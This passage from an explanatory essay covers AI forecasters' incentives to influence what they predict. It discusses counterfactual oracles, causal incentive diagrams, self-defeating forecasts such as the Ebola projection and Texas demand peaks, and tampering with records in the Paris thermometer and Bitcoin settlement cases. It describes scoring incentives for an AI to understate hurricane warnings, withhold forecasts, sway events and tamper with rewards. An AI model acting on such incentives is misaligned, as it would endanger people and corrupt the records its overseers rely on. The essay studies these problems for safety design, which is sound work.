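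Research raises a forecaster's score along the path other actions → evidence → forecast → score. The theorem therefore allows an instrumental control incentive over the evidence. The principal wants the forecaster to have this incentive, so this path should stay.

### A system that answers questions

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues applied an early version of the method to an oracle asked to predict a stock's price one week ahead. As with the bank run, people who read an answer may change the outcome, by trading on a predicted price or by abandoning a company predicted to go bankrupt. In the diagram, the question affects the answer, the answer affects the state of the world, and all three affect the reward. The problem comes from the path answer → world → reward.

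Their remedy is the counterfactual oracle, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2017. After somebody submits a question, a biased coin decides whether people read the oracle's answer. On heads, people read it and the reward is always zero, so no arrows lead to the reward. On tails, nobody reads it, so no arrow leads from the answer to the world, and a machine later gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The oracle would still gain on tails if it could control the stock price, so the intervention incentive remains. But neither the heads diagram nor the tails diagram has a complete path from the answer through the world to the reward, so there is no instrumental control incentive.

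The result depends on drawing two diagrams, one for heads and one for tails. A single diagram that includes the coin as a chance node needs both an arrow from the answer to the world, for heads, and an arrow from the world to the reward, for tails. Together these arrows form a path from the answer to the reward, although the oracle can't gain from it on any toss. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that these diagrams are not ideal when an earlier outcome determines which arrows apply.

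The coin removes the forecaster's reward for influencing people, but a prediction can still influence them. When the coin lands heads, people read the answer, and an honest prediction of bankruptcy could ruin the company. Carey defines a separate "impact incentive", which also covers the side effects of maximising a reward.

### Missing and faint arrows

The theorem assumes the diagram is correct, but the diagram represents what the designer believes about the world. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a Super Mario game in which the right sequence of moves makes the console run arbitrary code. A designer drawing a diagram of an AI playing this game would have little reason to include an arrow from the moves to the program that calculates the reward.

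The list of intervention incentives overstates what a forecaster can do, but it is useful because it shows where an overlooked arrow would matter. A principal who is sure that no arrow leads from the forecaster to the rain gauge can still see that the forecaster would gain from one, and lock the gauge.

A diagram that was right for one model can be wrong for its successor. If an AI can only produce text, the diagram has no arrow from its other actions to a Wikipedia page, but giving the AI a web browser adds one. A more capable model may also find a flaw in the scoring program that earlier models missed. Even if the AI doesn't change, an arrow from the forecast to the event can appear if people start to trust its forecasts and act on them.

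Principals can control some arrows more than others. Everitt and colleagues note in the 2021 paper that causal relationships often follow directly from how designers build an agent and its objective. For example, taking away an agent's permission to edit a database removes an arrow. The training method also matters. *MONA* (2025) uses the theorem to compare a short-sighted form of reinforcement learning with the ordinary kind. An ordinary agent has a control incentive over every state and reward that follows its action, while a MONA agent has one only over the immediate results. A principal can't redesign the public's reaction to a forecast, and can only prevent it by hiding the forecast.

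Strictly speaking, few arrows are missing. The computer that runs a rain forecaster warms the air around it, and because the atmosphere is chaotic, this can change where it rains some weeks later. But the forecaster can't predict whether a given action will make rain on a particular day more or less likely. Its expected score is therefore the same whichever action it takes, so it has no incentive to influence the rain, even though a causal path exists. In practice, a principal leaves out arrows like this one, which assumes that the forecaster can't work out their effects.

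The method also gives only a yes-or-no answer. A forecast on a blog with ten readers and one from a central bank can have the same diagram. The principal needs at least a rough estimate of *f* and the formulas in the previous section to work out how much the forecaster could gain. Carey lists the method's failure to measure an incentive's strength among its main limitations, and says that only a few later studies have used these concepts in practical experiments.

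### Who is making the decision?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found a subtler problem in an example from the 2021 paper. The example is a system that recommends posts and gets a reward when users click on them. It may gain by making users' opinions more extreme, because their clicks are then easier to predict. The 2021 paper proposed rewarding the system instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions. With this change, the diagram has no path from the posts through the user's changed opinions to the reward.

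Kenton and colleagues note that developers usually build such a model from past data on users' clicks, and those users' opinions may already have shifted in response to the posts they saw. If users reacted to posts differently, the model would predict different clicks, and the recommender would learn to show different posts. The recommender's behaviour therefore depends on how posts change people's opinions, but no path in the diagram shows this. The 2021 paper warned that the prediction must leave out changes in opinion, but the diagram is the same whether or not the prediction leaves them out.

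The same thing could happen to a principal who rewards a forecaster for agreeing with a second model instead of with the outcome. If published forecasts had influenced the past events that the second model learned from, the public's reactions would still affect the reward. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the path test is reliable only if the rule governing each chance or utility node stays the same when the rules for other nodes change.

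A diagram can also show the wrong decision-maker. In actor-critic learning, a common training method, one component (the critic) predicts the reward of each possible action and another (the actor) chooses the action with the highest prediction. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano noticed that a reasonable-looking diagram with the critic as the only decision-maker shows no control incentive over the state of the world or the reward. Yet the system as a whole learns to influence both. Kenton and colleagues show that a coarser diagram, which treats the whole system as one decision-maker, correctly includes these incentives.

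Many AI forecasters combine a main model with several helper agents, so a principal could easily make this mistake by drawing only the model that writes the final probability. The right boundary isn't always obvious. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) studies how several simple agents might inadvertently form a collective agent with goals that none of them has individually.

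All of these results assume a decision-maker that maximises the reward in the diagram. A trained model may not use a path that the diagram shows. It may also influence an event for a reason the diagram omits, such as a second reward for pleasing users, so a missing path rules out an incentive only for the rewards the principal included.

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. By this definition, a model whose parameters no longer change is usually not an agent, but the model together with its training process is. The incentives in a diagram therefore describe what training would favour, and the most important arrows are those that existed during training.

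Their definition also suggests an experiment in which one changes how the world responds to the system, retrains it, and checks whether its behaviour changes. An honest forecaster should also change its report if the public's new reaction moves the fixed point, so a test of a forecaster has to keep the fixed point where it is.

A developer could train one copy of a forecaster with a simulated public that ignores forecasts, and another with a public that raises the event's probability by three points for every ten points added to the forecast. The fixed point is 80% in both simulations. An honest forecaster reports 80% in both, while one that maximises the quadratic score reports 80% when the public ignores it and 100% when the public reacts. A gap between the two copies would be evidence that the forecaster had learned to exploit its influence. If there were no gap, it might still learn to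 do so with longer training or a more reactive public.

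## Which kinds of events are beyond a forecaster's influence?

A causal diagram is only as accurate as the principal's knowledge of which arrows exist. Knowing the arrows for a real event requires some understanding of its subject, such as storms, voters or banks. Four questions cover most of what the principal needs to know.

### Four questions about an event

An event is beyond a forecaster's influence only if publishing the forecast can't change it. For example, *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* points out that predicting when the Sun will expand and swallow the Earth doesn't affect how fast it burns hydrogen. Human affairs are different because people respond to predictions. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, notes that predictions of inflation affect what consumers do, predictions of crime affect where police go, and predictions of mortality affect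 who uses healthcare.

Whether a forecaster can change an event through actions other than its forecast depends on its tools. A program that only returns a number can take no other action, but an agent with a web browser and a budget can also write to people, hire them or trade.

A forecaster can have more influence over an event when there is more time before it resolves, because more people can read the forecast and react, and the forecaster can carry out slower plans. A short deadline does little to prevent a forecast from influencing share prices, because trading programs react within seconds.

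Judgments about which events a forecaster can't influence, like causal diagrams, can be right for one model but wrong for a more capable successor. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a recession forecast that harms the economy by unsettling investors, and predicts that AI forecasts will have more influence of this kind as they improve. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) calls it a natural worry that a sufficiently capable model might learn to influence the world it is meant to model.

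The table applies these questions to eleven kinds of event, from safest to least safe. It assumes that the forecaster is an AI agent with a web browser and a modest budget, and that anyone can read its forecasts.

| Event | Can the published forecast change it? | Can another action change it? | Usual time before resolution | Effect of greater capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eclipses and asteroid passes | No, unless it warns of an impact years ahead | Eclipses no; asteroids only with a spacecraft | Days to decades | None for eclipses, slight for asteroids |
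| Tomorrow's weather | No | Slightly, by seeding a suitable cloud | Hours | Slight: better choice of clouds |
| Earthquakes | No | Mostly small ones, by pumping fluid underground | Months to years | Slight: better knowledge of faults |
| Seasonal climate | Hardly | Slightly, by repeated seeding; perhaps more by dimming sunlight | Months | Moderate, but it needs a lot of equipment |
| Epidemics | Yes: warnings bring aid and caution | Yes, by helping or hindering control | Weeks to months | Large |
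| Wildfires | Slightly: warnings bring campfire bans | Yes: one person with a match is enough | Days to months | Moderate: it could hire or persuade that person |
| Elections | Yes, through turnout and campaigning | Yes, by persuading voters | Months | Large: more persuasive messages |
| Prices | Yes, often at once | Yes, by trading | Seconds to years | Large: more money and more followers |
| Bank runs | Yes, and it can cause one | Yes, by spreading rumours | Days to months | Large |
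| A company's product launch | Yes, if its managers read the forecast | Yes, especially if the agent works on the product | Weeks to months | Large: agents do more of the work |
| The forecaster's own future outputs | Yes | Yes, completely | Until it answers | None: control is already complete |

The two ends of the table are firm, but the order in the middle is a matter of judgement. For example, wildfires rank above elections because an AI agent acts mainly through text and software, so it can address voters directly but would need a person to light a fire. The order would reverse for an agent that controlled drones.

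Prices rank below elections because there is better evidence that forecasts change prices. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a review of whether prediction markets bring about what they predict, finds the strongest evidence in finance, where people respond quickly and researchers can observe what they do. Its clearest case is traders using published odds of interest-rate decisions to adjust their positions. In politics, where the evidence is weaker, the best recent example is the betting on whether Joe Biden would withdraw from the 2024 presidential race, but the jump in the odds after his debate with Donald Trump largely reversed. According to the paper, nobody has yet separated the effect of market odds from the effect of the news that moved them.

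A product launch is riskier still, because a few people decide it. Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Issues Notable Prediction Markets Advisory and Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* reports that in March 2026 the US regulator of prediction markets encouraged exchanges to consider whether contracts that depend on one person or a small group are easier to manipulate. An AI agent that writes the product's code belongs to the small group that decides the launch.

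When a forecaster predicts its own future output, its score measures only its control over that output. Suppose someone asks a model how likely its next answer is to contain the word "blue". The model can say 100%, write "blue" and get a perfect score without knowing anything about the world. A less obvious example is asking an AI forecaster whether an AI will win the next Metaculus Cup when that forecaster is competing in it.

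### Moving an asteroid

People have deliberately changed an asteroid's path, so even asteroid orbits are not always beyond human influence. In September 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 170 metres wide that orbits a larger one, Didymos. *Orbital period change of Dimorphos due to the DART kinetic impact* reports that the crash shortened the time Dimorphos takes to complete an orbit by 33 minutes, give or take one minute. That is almost 5% of the original 11 hours and 55 minutes.

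Whether an asteroid hits the Earth depends on its path around the Sun, which changed far less. According to NASA, the speed of Didymos and Dimorphos around the Sun changed by 11.7 micrometres per second, and their 770-day orbit changed by 0.15 seconds. The Earth takes about three and a half minutes to travel its own radius, so if the pair had been heading for the centre of the Earth, a change of 0.15 seconds per orbit would have needed roughly 1,400 orbits, or 3,000 years, to make them miss. The same push would move a lone asteroid the size of Dimorphos much further, because Didymos makes up most of the pair's mass.

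The DART mission cost $324.5 million, according to The Planetary Society's *DART, NASA's test to stop an asteroid from hitting Earth*, and the spacecraft launched in November 2021, ten months before it hit its target asteroid. Nobody could build and fly such a mission in time to change an asteroid pass next week. Over decades, though, a forecaster might change an asteroid's path just by making a prediction. If it credibly predicted that an asteroid would hit the Earth in 2060, governments would probably launch a mission to deflect it, and the prediction would turn out to be wrong.

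The forecaster would also gain very little from interfering with most asteroids. Astronomers can already predict a typical pass with near certainty, so an honest forecast earns close to the maximum score. Crashing a spacecraft into an asteroid could even lower the score by making the orbit harder to predict. The DART spacecraft's momentum alone would have shortened Dimorphos's orbit by about seven minutes. Scientists knew that debris flying off the asteroid could add considerably to this, but they didn't know how much. A forecaster scored on predicting how long the orbit takes would probably have done better if DART had missed.

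### Making it snow

Weather is uncertain enough to tempt a forecaster to interfere, and changing it costs less than changing an asteroid's path. In cloud seeding, an aircraft releases silver iodide into a cloud of water droplets that are still liquid below freezing. Ice crystals form around the particles, grow and fall as snow. Researchers have difficulty measuring the effect because they rarely know how much snow would have fallen anyway.

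Friedrich, Ikeda and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying snowfall from orographic cloud seeding*, dealt with this by studying three days in Idaho in January 2017 when little or no natural snow fell. A seeding aircraft flew back and forth across the wind, and radar then showed lines of snow developing downwind. Gauges on the ground recorded between 0.05 and 0.3 millimetres of extra water as these lines passed over. In the most productive case, 24 minutes of seeding yielded about 340,000 cubic metres of water over a wide area. These are the best measurements of the effect, but they are close to the limit of what the instruments can detect. The smallest increase was within the gauge's margin of error, and on one of the days a second gauge at the same site showed no noticeable increase.

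This helps settle whether a principal can safely reward forecasts of Saturday's rain. The question in the opening example was whether a gauge would record at least one millimetre. An extra 0.3 millimetres changes the answer only if between 0.7 and 1 millimetre would have fallen naturally. Suppose the natural total is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 3 millimetres, and seeding reliably adds 0.3. Seeding then raises the chance of a yes from 67% to 77%, which adds about 0.087 to an honest forecaster's expected quadratic score. If the principal pays £1,000 per unit of score, the forecaster gains about £87 on average, which is probably less than the cost of hiring the aircraft. The forecaster would also need a suitable cloud on the right day.

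Cloud seeding matters more over a whole season. GAO's *Cloud Seeding Technology* (2024), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, found estimates of extra precipitation ranging from 0 to 20 percent. Idaho Power, an electricity company that seeds clouds from November to April, sees an average increase of about 10 percent, according to National Geographic's *Can This Army of Drones Solve the West's Water Crisis?* (2026). An operator that seeds all winter could therefore meaningfully affect the outcome of a question about total winter snowfall in one river basin.

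New equipment may increase these effects. Rainmaker, which seeds clouds with drones instead of aircraft, told National Geographic that it had produced 143 million gallons of water (about 540,000 cubic metres) in early 2026. Katja Friedrich, who led the Idaho analysis, sees promise in the drones but is sceptical of the company's figures. The relevant technology for whole regions is solar geoengineering, which GAO (2026) distinguishes from cloud seeding because it aims to change the climate on a larger scale.

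Whether an event is exogenous depends on the forecaster's means and the time available. Tomorrow's rain is exogenous for a language model that only returns a number, and very nearly so for an agent that can hire an aircraft to seed clouds. Next winter's snowfall in an Idaho valley is exogenous for the language model but not for Idaho Power, which runs a cloud-seeding program. An asteroid pass next week is exogenous for everyone, but an impact forty years away is exogenous for almost nobody, because there is time to deflect the asteroid. In practice, the principal can treat an event as exogenous if neither the forecaster nor the people who read its forecast could predictably change the answer before the question resolves.

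### How wording moves a question between classes

Two questions about the same event can belong in different rows of the table, because a forecast can affect one answer more than the other. When a hurricane is three days from the coast, no forecast will change where it makes landfall. But a frightening forecast can reduce the number of deaths by making people leave. Forecasts have less effect on property damage, because residents can board up their windows but can't move their houses. Whether the governor orders an evacuation depends almost entirely on how people react to forecasts.

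The same distinction applies to other disasters. A principal can ask how high a river will rise or whether a town will flood, and a warning months ahead could lead the town to build a dike. In each case, asking about the physical hazard is safer than asking about the harm it does to people, because people can protect themselves.

Whether a forecaster can influence the answer to a question also depends on the threshold it uses. On 20 January 2017, the natural clouds over the Idaho test area would have produced no snow, but seeding left 0.28 millimetres of water in the gauge at the Silver Creek site. Seeding therefore changed the answer to "Will any snow fall at Silver Creek tonight?" but not to "Will at least one millimetre fall?"

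Adding a condition can also remove a forecast's influence. Boeken and colleagues call a target "forecast-invariant" if its probability doesn't depend on the forecast. In symbols,

P(*Y* | *A*, do(*F*)) = P(*Y* | *A*),

where *Y* is the outcome, *A* is the condition, and do(*F*) means that somebody sets the forecast to *F* regardless of the evidence. The number of hurricane deaths is not forecast-invariant, because forecasts affect how many people leave. The number of deaths given that 80% of residents leave comes much closer, though a forecast might still affect which residents leave and how early. They also prove that if the principal knows only the causal diagram, it can be sure that a correct forecast exists only when the diagram rules out any effect of the forecast on *Y* once *A* is given.

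The most famous forecast of the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa was conditional in this way. In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported ones. The estimate assumed no additional interventions and no changes in behaviour, according to the CDC's review, *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, by Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues. The same model predicted that transmission would fall substantially by mid-January if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or similar care and burials were safe.

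A conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition doesn't come true. Countries did send aid, so nobody can check the figure of 1.4 million against an outcome. The forecaster may also gain by influencing whether the condition comes true, as it did in the earlier example of a decision-maker choosing between two options.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

The CDC's projection may have helped prevent the epidemic it described. *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) defines a self-defeating prophecy as a prediction that prevents what it predicts from happening. It is the converse of the sociologist Robert Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy. International Business Times reported that the count stood at only 22,369 cases shortly after the CDC's target date. Ten countries had supplied about $2.2 billion in aid by March 2015.

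It is hard to tell how much of this the forecast caused. Meltzer and colleagues say that American officials recommended the increase in aid based on the projection "and other factors", including a United Nations assessment of the affected countries' needs. The estimate without intervention may also have been too high. The model also predicted that transmission would drop quickly once enough patients were isolated, and this happened in Liberia and Sierra Leone, which is stronger evidence that the model was sound.

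Electricity demand in Texas is a better-documented case, because it recurs every summer and money depends on it. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, finds the 15-minute interval with the highest demand in each of the four summer months. A large customer's consumption in those four intervals determines its transmission charge for the following year, so large customers forecast the peaks and cut their consumption when they expect one. *ERCOT's 4CP Summer Demand Roller Coaster Takes Off as Storage Flips Outcomes*, an analysis by the energy data company Grid Status, describes how these cuts stop the predicted peaks from occurring.

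*The response of large industrial energy consumers* (Zarnikau and Thal, 2013) found that large industrial customers cut their use by up to 4% around expected peaks, usually for two or three hours because they couldn't tell which interval would count towards their charges. Bitcoin mines and data centres have since made demand much more flexible. ERCOT's *Strategic Discussion on Resource Adequacy and the Role of Demand Response* (2026) concludes that the charges drive large reductions in demand during summer peak hours.

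In June 2024, most operators believed that the month's peak had come on Thursday the 27th. Many large customers kept cutting their use over the next few days, but nearly all stopped doing so on Sunday the 30th because no peak had ever fallen on a Sunday. The official peak came at 17:45 that day and was 230 megawatts higher than Thursday's. This was partly because ERCOT subtracts battery charging from total demand, and batteries had charged far more on Thursday. But Grid Status notes that a handful of Bitcoin sites were each large enough to have moved the peak alone. By its formula, a site that used 100 megawatts more on Sunday than on Thursday would have added about $1.7 million to its own charges.

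Such reactions can lower a forecaster's score. Suppose that Thursday has a 90% chance of being the month's peak if customers ignore the forecast, and that every ten percentage points in the published forecast lower this chance by five percentage points. A forecaster that tells only the principal can honestly say 90% and expect a quadratic score of 0.82. If it publishes 90%, customers cut their use, the chance falls to 45%, and the expected score is only 0.10. It would have scored 0.50 by saying 50% without looking at the weather. The only honest public forecast is 60%, because publishing it lowers the chance to 60%, and its expected score is 0.52.

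So the score penalises a forecaster that understands the weather but ignores how customers respond to its forecasts. It also gives the forecaster a reason to withhold forecasts or make them too vague to act on. If it can do either, it can recover some of the 0.30 that it loses when customers act on its forecasts.

Rewarding accuracy becomes dangerous when the forecast is a warning. Suppose that a hurricane is 90% likely to kill more than 100 people without an evacuation and 10% likely to do so with one, and that the governor orders an evacuation whenever the forecast is above 70%. A forecast of 71% would trigger the evacuation and have an expected score of 0.08. A forecast of 70% would leave everyone at home and have an expected score of 0.74, the highest possible. The forecaster therefore does best by understating the danger just enough that nobody leaves. If the governor's threshold were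 below 50%, the forecaster would instead do best by triggering the evacuation. A forecaster scored on where the hurricane makes landfall has no reason to distort its forecast in either case.

An election forecast can change the result in either direction. In Chan's example, supporters stay at home. A forecaster interviewed for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024), a study of the harms that forecasts can do, called this kind of effect a "self-destructive forecast". *Price as Focal Point* adds that a visible lead can mobilise the trailing side. But a lead can also attract donors and press coverage, which helps the favourite. Before the campaign starts, a principal may not know whether a forecast will help or hurt the predicted winner.

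### What the restriction would cost

A principal could reward only forecasts of events near the top of the table, but this would exclude recessions, wars, epidemics and elections, which are among the things people most want to know about. People often want these forecasts partly because they can act on them and change the outcome, which is also why the forecasts are unsafe to reward. The Ebola projection, for example, was valuable because governments could act on it and prevent the projected cases.

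A farmer who harvests early because of a rain forecast saves the crop without changing the rain, but a central bank that cuts interest rates because of a recession forecast makes the recession less likely. Rewarding an AI only for predicting events it can't influence therefore sacrifices little when people use forecasts to adapt to an event, but a great deal when they use them to prevent it.

When a forecaster could influence the answer to a question, the principal can sometimes split the question and reward forecasts of only the parts the forecaster can't influence. To estimate hurricane deaths, the principal could reward forecasts of the storm's path, wind speed and rainfall, and have people work out how many residents would leave. For an epidemic, it could reward forecasts of laboratory results, such as how long the virus survives on a surface, as long as the forecaster has no part in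 the experiment. Splitting the question doesn't help much with elections or wars, because nearly every part depends on people's decisions.

The safest events are also poor training material. Astronomers can calculate eclipses to within seconds, so a model would learn little from predicting them. Weather is much better because it is uncertain, resolves within days and provides thousands of new questions every day. A model that learned to forecast rain might not be good at forecasting treaties, though.

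A principal could instead allow questions about human choices when the forecast has very little influence on the outcome. If a hundred-point change in the forecast moved the event's probability by at most one point, the limit described earlier would keep the error of the highest-scoring report below half a percentage point under the quadratic rule. Many questions probably qualify, such as who will win a council election in a town where nobody reads the forecast. But the principal would need to estimate the forecast's influence for each question. That estimate would cover only the published forecast, and an agent with a browser could still affect the election in other ways, such as by writing to the town's voters.

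## Can the record of an event be manipulated when the event cannot?

Rewarding forecasts of an event that nobody can influence is still unsafe if somebody can alter the record, for example by pouring water into a rain gauge. The record is often easier to change than the event. Adding 0.3 millimetres of snow in Idaho took an aircraft and a suitable cloud, while raising the official temperature reading for Paris by five degrees may have taken only a hair dryer.

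### The Paris thermometer

The prediction market Polymarket offers daily bets on the highest temperature in Paris. Until April 2026 it settled them using a single sensor run by the national weather service, Météo-France, at Charles de Gaulle airport.

On 6 April, the temperature averaged 18 °C in the afternoon. Around seven in the evening, the sensor's reading jumped to 22 °C and then dropped back, as Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim reported in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. A Polymarket user who had bet on 22 °C won $14,000.

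The second spike, on 15 April, is better documented. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the reading reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and had started to fall when it jumped from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C in twelve minutes. Humidity fell sharply at about the same time, as it would with a heat source beside the sensor, because warming air lowers its relative humidity. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one trader bet $119 that the temperature would pass about 18 °C and made a profit of $21,398. Those odds implied a chance of about 0.6%. The bet was 20 times the trader's usual size, and the trader later deleted the account.

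Reports of the total winnings differ widely. Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* gives about $34,000 for the two days. dev.ua's *Criminals likely made tens of thousands of dollars at Polymarket* cites a Guardian report that three accounts made more than $280,000 on 15 April alone.

Members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, flagged both spikes to Météo-France. So did Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies insurance policies that pay out according to the same station's readings. Météo-France's technicians inspected the station, and the agency then filed a complaint with the airport police alleging tampering with an automated data processing system. On 19 April, Polymarket switched to a sensor at another Paris airport, Le Bourget.

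The claim that someone heated the sensor with a hair dryer comes from speculation on internet forums. Nobody has confirmed it, but it is at least feasible. The sensor stands on a public road, according to Engadget, and a meteorologist told Kelly, a DL News reporter, that holding a portable heat source near such a sensor for a few minutes would raise the reading by several degrees and leave no obvious trace.

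An analysis cited by NPR found that no other station in the area recorded the second spike, which is good evidence that something warmed the sensor and not the city. There is much less public evidence about who did it. The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an investigation on 4 May, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a statement by the French gambling regulator, ANJ. No arrest or charge has been reported, and the regulator's July statement still described the sensors only as possibly hacked. The regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket on 16 July, mainly because the site is not authorised in France. Polymarket has since challenged the order, according to Dawson's *Polymarket challenges French gambling regulator's blocking action* (2026).

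The spike would also have hurt an honest forecaster who had nothing to do with it. If the forecaster had agreed with the market that evening and given the trader's side a 0.6% chance, it would have scored about −5.2 under the logarithmic rule instead of −0.006. That penalty is larger than the total from 800 ordinary days of being right. If the forecaster were an AI in training, training on that score would have made it less confident about the weather, or led it to forecast tampering.

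### Five minutes of Bitcoin

In Paris, somebody seems to have changed the record without changing the weather. On a financial market, the record is a price, and anyone with enough money can move it by trading. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), by Dai, Jia and Yu of Stanford University and Singapore Management University, studies a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is at least as high at the end of a five-minute window as at the start.

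Suppose a trader holds many "up" contracts, and with ten seconds left Bitcoin is slightly below its starting price. The trader can buy Bitcoin on a large exchange and push the price above that level. The price may then fall back, but by then the contracts have paid out. The push can be small, because the median price change over five minutes was only 0.066%.

To look for such pushes, the researchers combined over 60 million Polymarket trades, which are public on a blockchain, with trading records from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. They compared the eight weeks after the five-minute contract launched on 12 February 2026 with a period in 2025, before Polymarket offered any of these short contracts. After the launch, net buying or selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of each five-minute window, relative to the rest of the window, was about 50% higher than in the earlier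 period. The increase was much larger in the 6% of windows where the contract's price was still near even odds, when a push is most likely to decide the result. In those windows, about a quarter of the final price movement reversed within ten seconds, which would not be expected if real news had moved the price.

They then classed a window as manipulated if trading in its last ten seconds, relative to its typical trading, was in the top tenth. This gave about 1,600 windows. The measure doesn't depend on who won, so it is useful for studying outcomes, but it can't be used to estimate how common manipulation was, because any data has a top tenth. When one side's market odds were at least 90% just before the close, that side lost 1% of the time in normal windows and 34% of the time when a push went against it. The researchers also identified 821 accounts, out of about 243,000, that broke even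 in the other windows but gained $8.2 million in the manipulated ones, where ordinary traders lost $7.6 million.

Some of these numbers would look suspicious even if nobody had manipulated anything. A large burst of selling makes some favourites lose whatever the reason for it, and accounts chosen for their profits in certain windows will show profits there. The timing is harder to explain innocently, because the bursts began when the contract launched and were largest where they could be profitable.

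Profits from the manipulation also nearly disappeared when the settlement rule changed. In August, a few weeks after the press reported the first version of the study, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, and from 14 August the average covered the final 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price only a sixth as far. In the 79 days before the change, 921 accounts that met the study's definition of manipulators made $7.4 million in manipulated windows. In the 79 days after 14 August, the same accounts made $8,000. Some of that fall would be expected in any group picked for its past winnings, but the bursts and reversals on Binance mostly stopped as well.

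The study's other proposal is a longer window. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract had the same settlement rule as the five-minute one, but it raised trading in the last ten seconds by only about 7%, with no reversal. With more time, the price usually moves further from where it started, so a push of a given size is less likely to decide the result. If the price moves randomly, tripling the window makes a near tie about 40% less likely. The researchers observed a larger drop than that, so other factors probably discouraged pushes too.

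### What US law asks of exchanges

A better thermometer or a longer averaging period doesn't prevent manipulation when a bettor can influence the event itself. A person who bets that a wildfire will spread can light another fire, and satellites will record it accurately. A candidate who bets against herself can withdraw from the race or stop campaigning. If she bets on her own victory, she already had an incentive to win, but she may still be trading on private polls.

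In the US, the Commodity Exchange Act covers both problems by requiring exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), repeated this requirement in guidance in March 2026. According to The Block's *CFTC unveils sweeping rule proposal for fast-growing prediction markets*, the guidance treats exchanges as the front-line regulators, responsible for ensuring that their own contracts qualify. This arrangement has an obvious weakness, because an exchange earns fees from the contracts it judges.

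In June, the CFTC proposed new rules on which contracts are against the public interest. The proposal would replace an outright ban on five kinds of contract with a case-by-case review, and would treat contracts on final scores more favorably than contracts on one person's actions, according to Cahill's *CFTC Event Contract Proposal Outlines the Way Ahead for Prediction Markets* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Proposes New Rules for Events Contracts on Prediction Markets* says the review would consider the risk of manipulation and any weakness in how the contract settles. Manatt's *CFTC Defines the Rules of the Road for Prediction Markets* gives the example that a bet on who wins the World Cup would fare better than a bet on whether a star striker gets injured.

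The proposal keeps the manipulation standard. Dai and colleagues argue that short contracts on asset prices raise the concern this standard is meant to address. The standard didn't protect anyone in Paris because the bets were on Polymarket's overseas exchange, which US regulators don't oversee.

The word "readily" makes the standard a matter of degree, unlike the path test on a causal diagram. A principal choosing questions for an AI could apply the standard by weighing the gain from interfering against the difficulty, as described earlier.

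### Making a record harder to change

One remedy is to use several instruments and take the median reading. If three stations read 17 °C, 17 °C and 22 °C, the median is 17 °C, while the average is 18.7 °C. Somebody would have to tamper with two stations to change the median. But the principal has to find or pay for the extra instruments, and many facts, such as a company's sales figures or a court's ruling, have only one official source.

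The instruments also have to be independent of each other. The Bitcoin contract already used a price feed called Chainlink, which combines prices from many exchanges and takes medians at two stages. This didn't prevent the manipulation, because traders who profit from price differences between exchanges quickly close those differences. Moving the price on Binance therefore moved the prices on other exchanges too. By contrast, tampering with a thermometer at one airport doesn't change the reading at another.

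Averaging over time worked well for Bitcoin, where holding the price up for a whole minute is expensive. It would work less well for a thermometer. A five-degree rise lasting twelve minutes adds at most one degree to an hourly average, but somebody with a spare battery could keep heating the sensor for an hour. Averaging also changes what is being predicted. A farmer worried about frost needs to know the night's lowest temperature, which an hourly average can hide. Longer windows also give the model fewer scores to learn from, because a day has 288 five-minute windows but only 96 fifteen-minute ones.

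A principal can also keep the source secret, or choose it at random after the event. Suppose five stations would normally give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, and the chance of a yes is 60%. A forecaster that controls the only station used for scoring can raise its expected quadratic score from 0.52 to 1. If the principal draws one of the five at random afterwards, a forecaster that controls only one station can raise the chance of a yes to 68% and its expected score to about 0.56. A fifth of the control gives it less than a tenth of the gain, because each further increase in the chance of a yes adds more to the expected score than the one before.

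However, real stations sometimes disagree, so the draw adds luck to the score. Bettors would also have to trust the exchange not to pick the station that suits it. A developer training an AI has no customers on the other side of the bet, so a secret source is easier to use in training than on a market.

Finally, a person can check the record before anyone calculates a score. Comparing the airport sensor with its neighbours would have revealed the Paris spikes, and several people did notice them, but the winning bets were paid anyway. Review has to come before payment, which delays every score, and nobody can carefully check thousands of questions a day. Reviewers can also be influenced. Insurance Journal mentions an Israeli journalist who described being pressured by Polymarket users to change a news report that served as the record of missile strikes outside Jerusalem.

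### From bettors to AI forecasters

AI researchers studied the same problem before prediction markets became popular. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2019) say an agent normally earns reward by changing the world to match its objective, and they define reward tampering as any behaviour that changes the objective to match the world instead. They distinguish this from reward gaming, where the agent exploits a mistake in the objective but leaves the scoring process alone. An AI that wins points through a badly worded question is gaming, while one that edits the question's data source is tampering.

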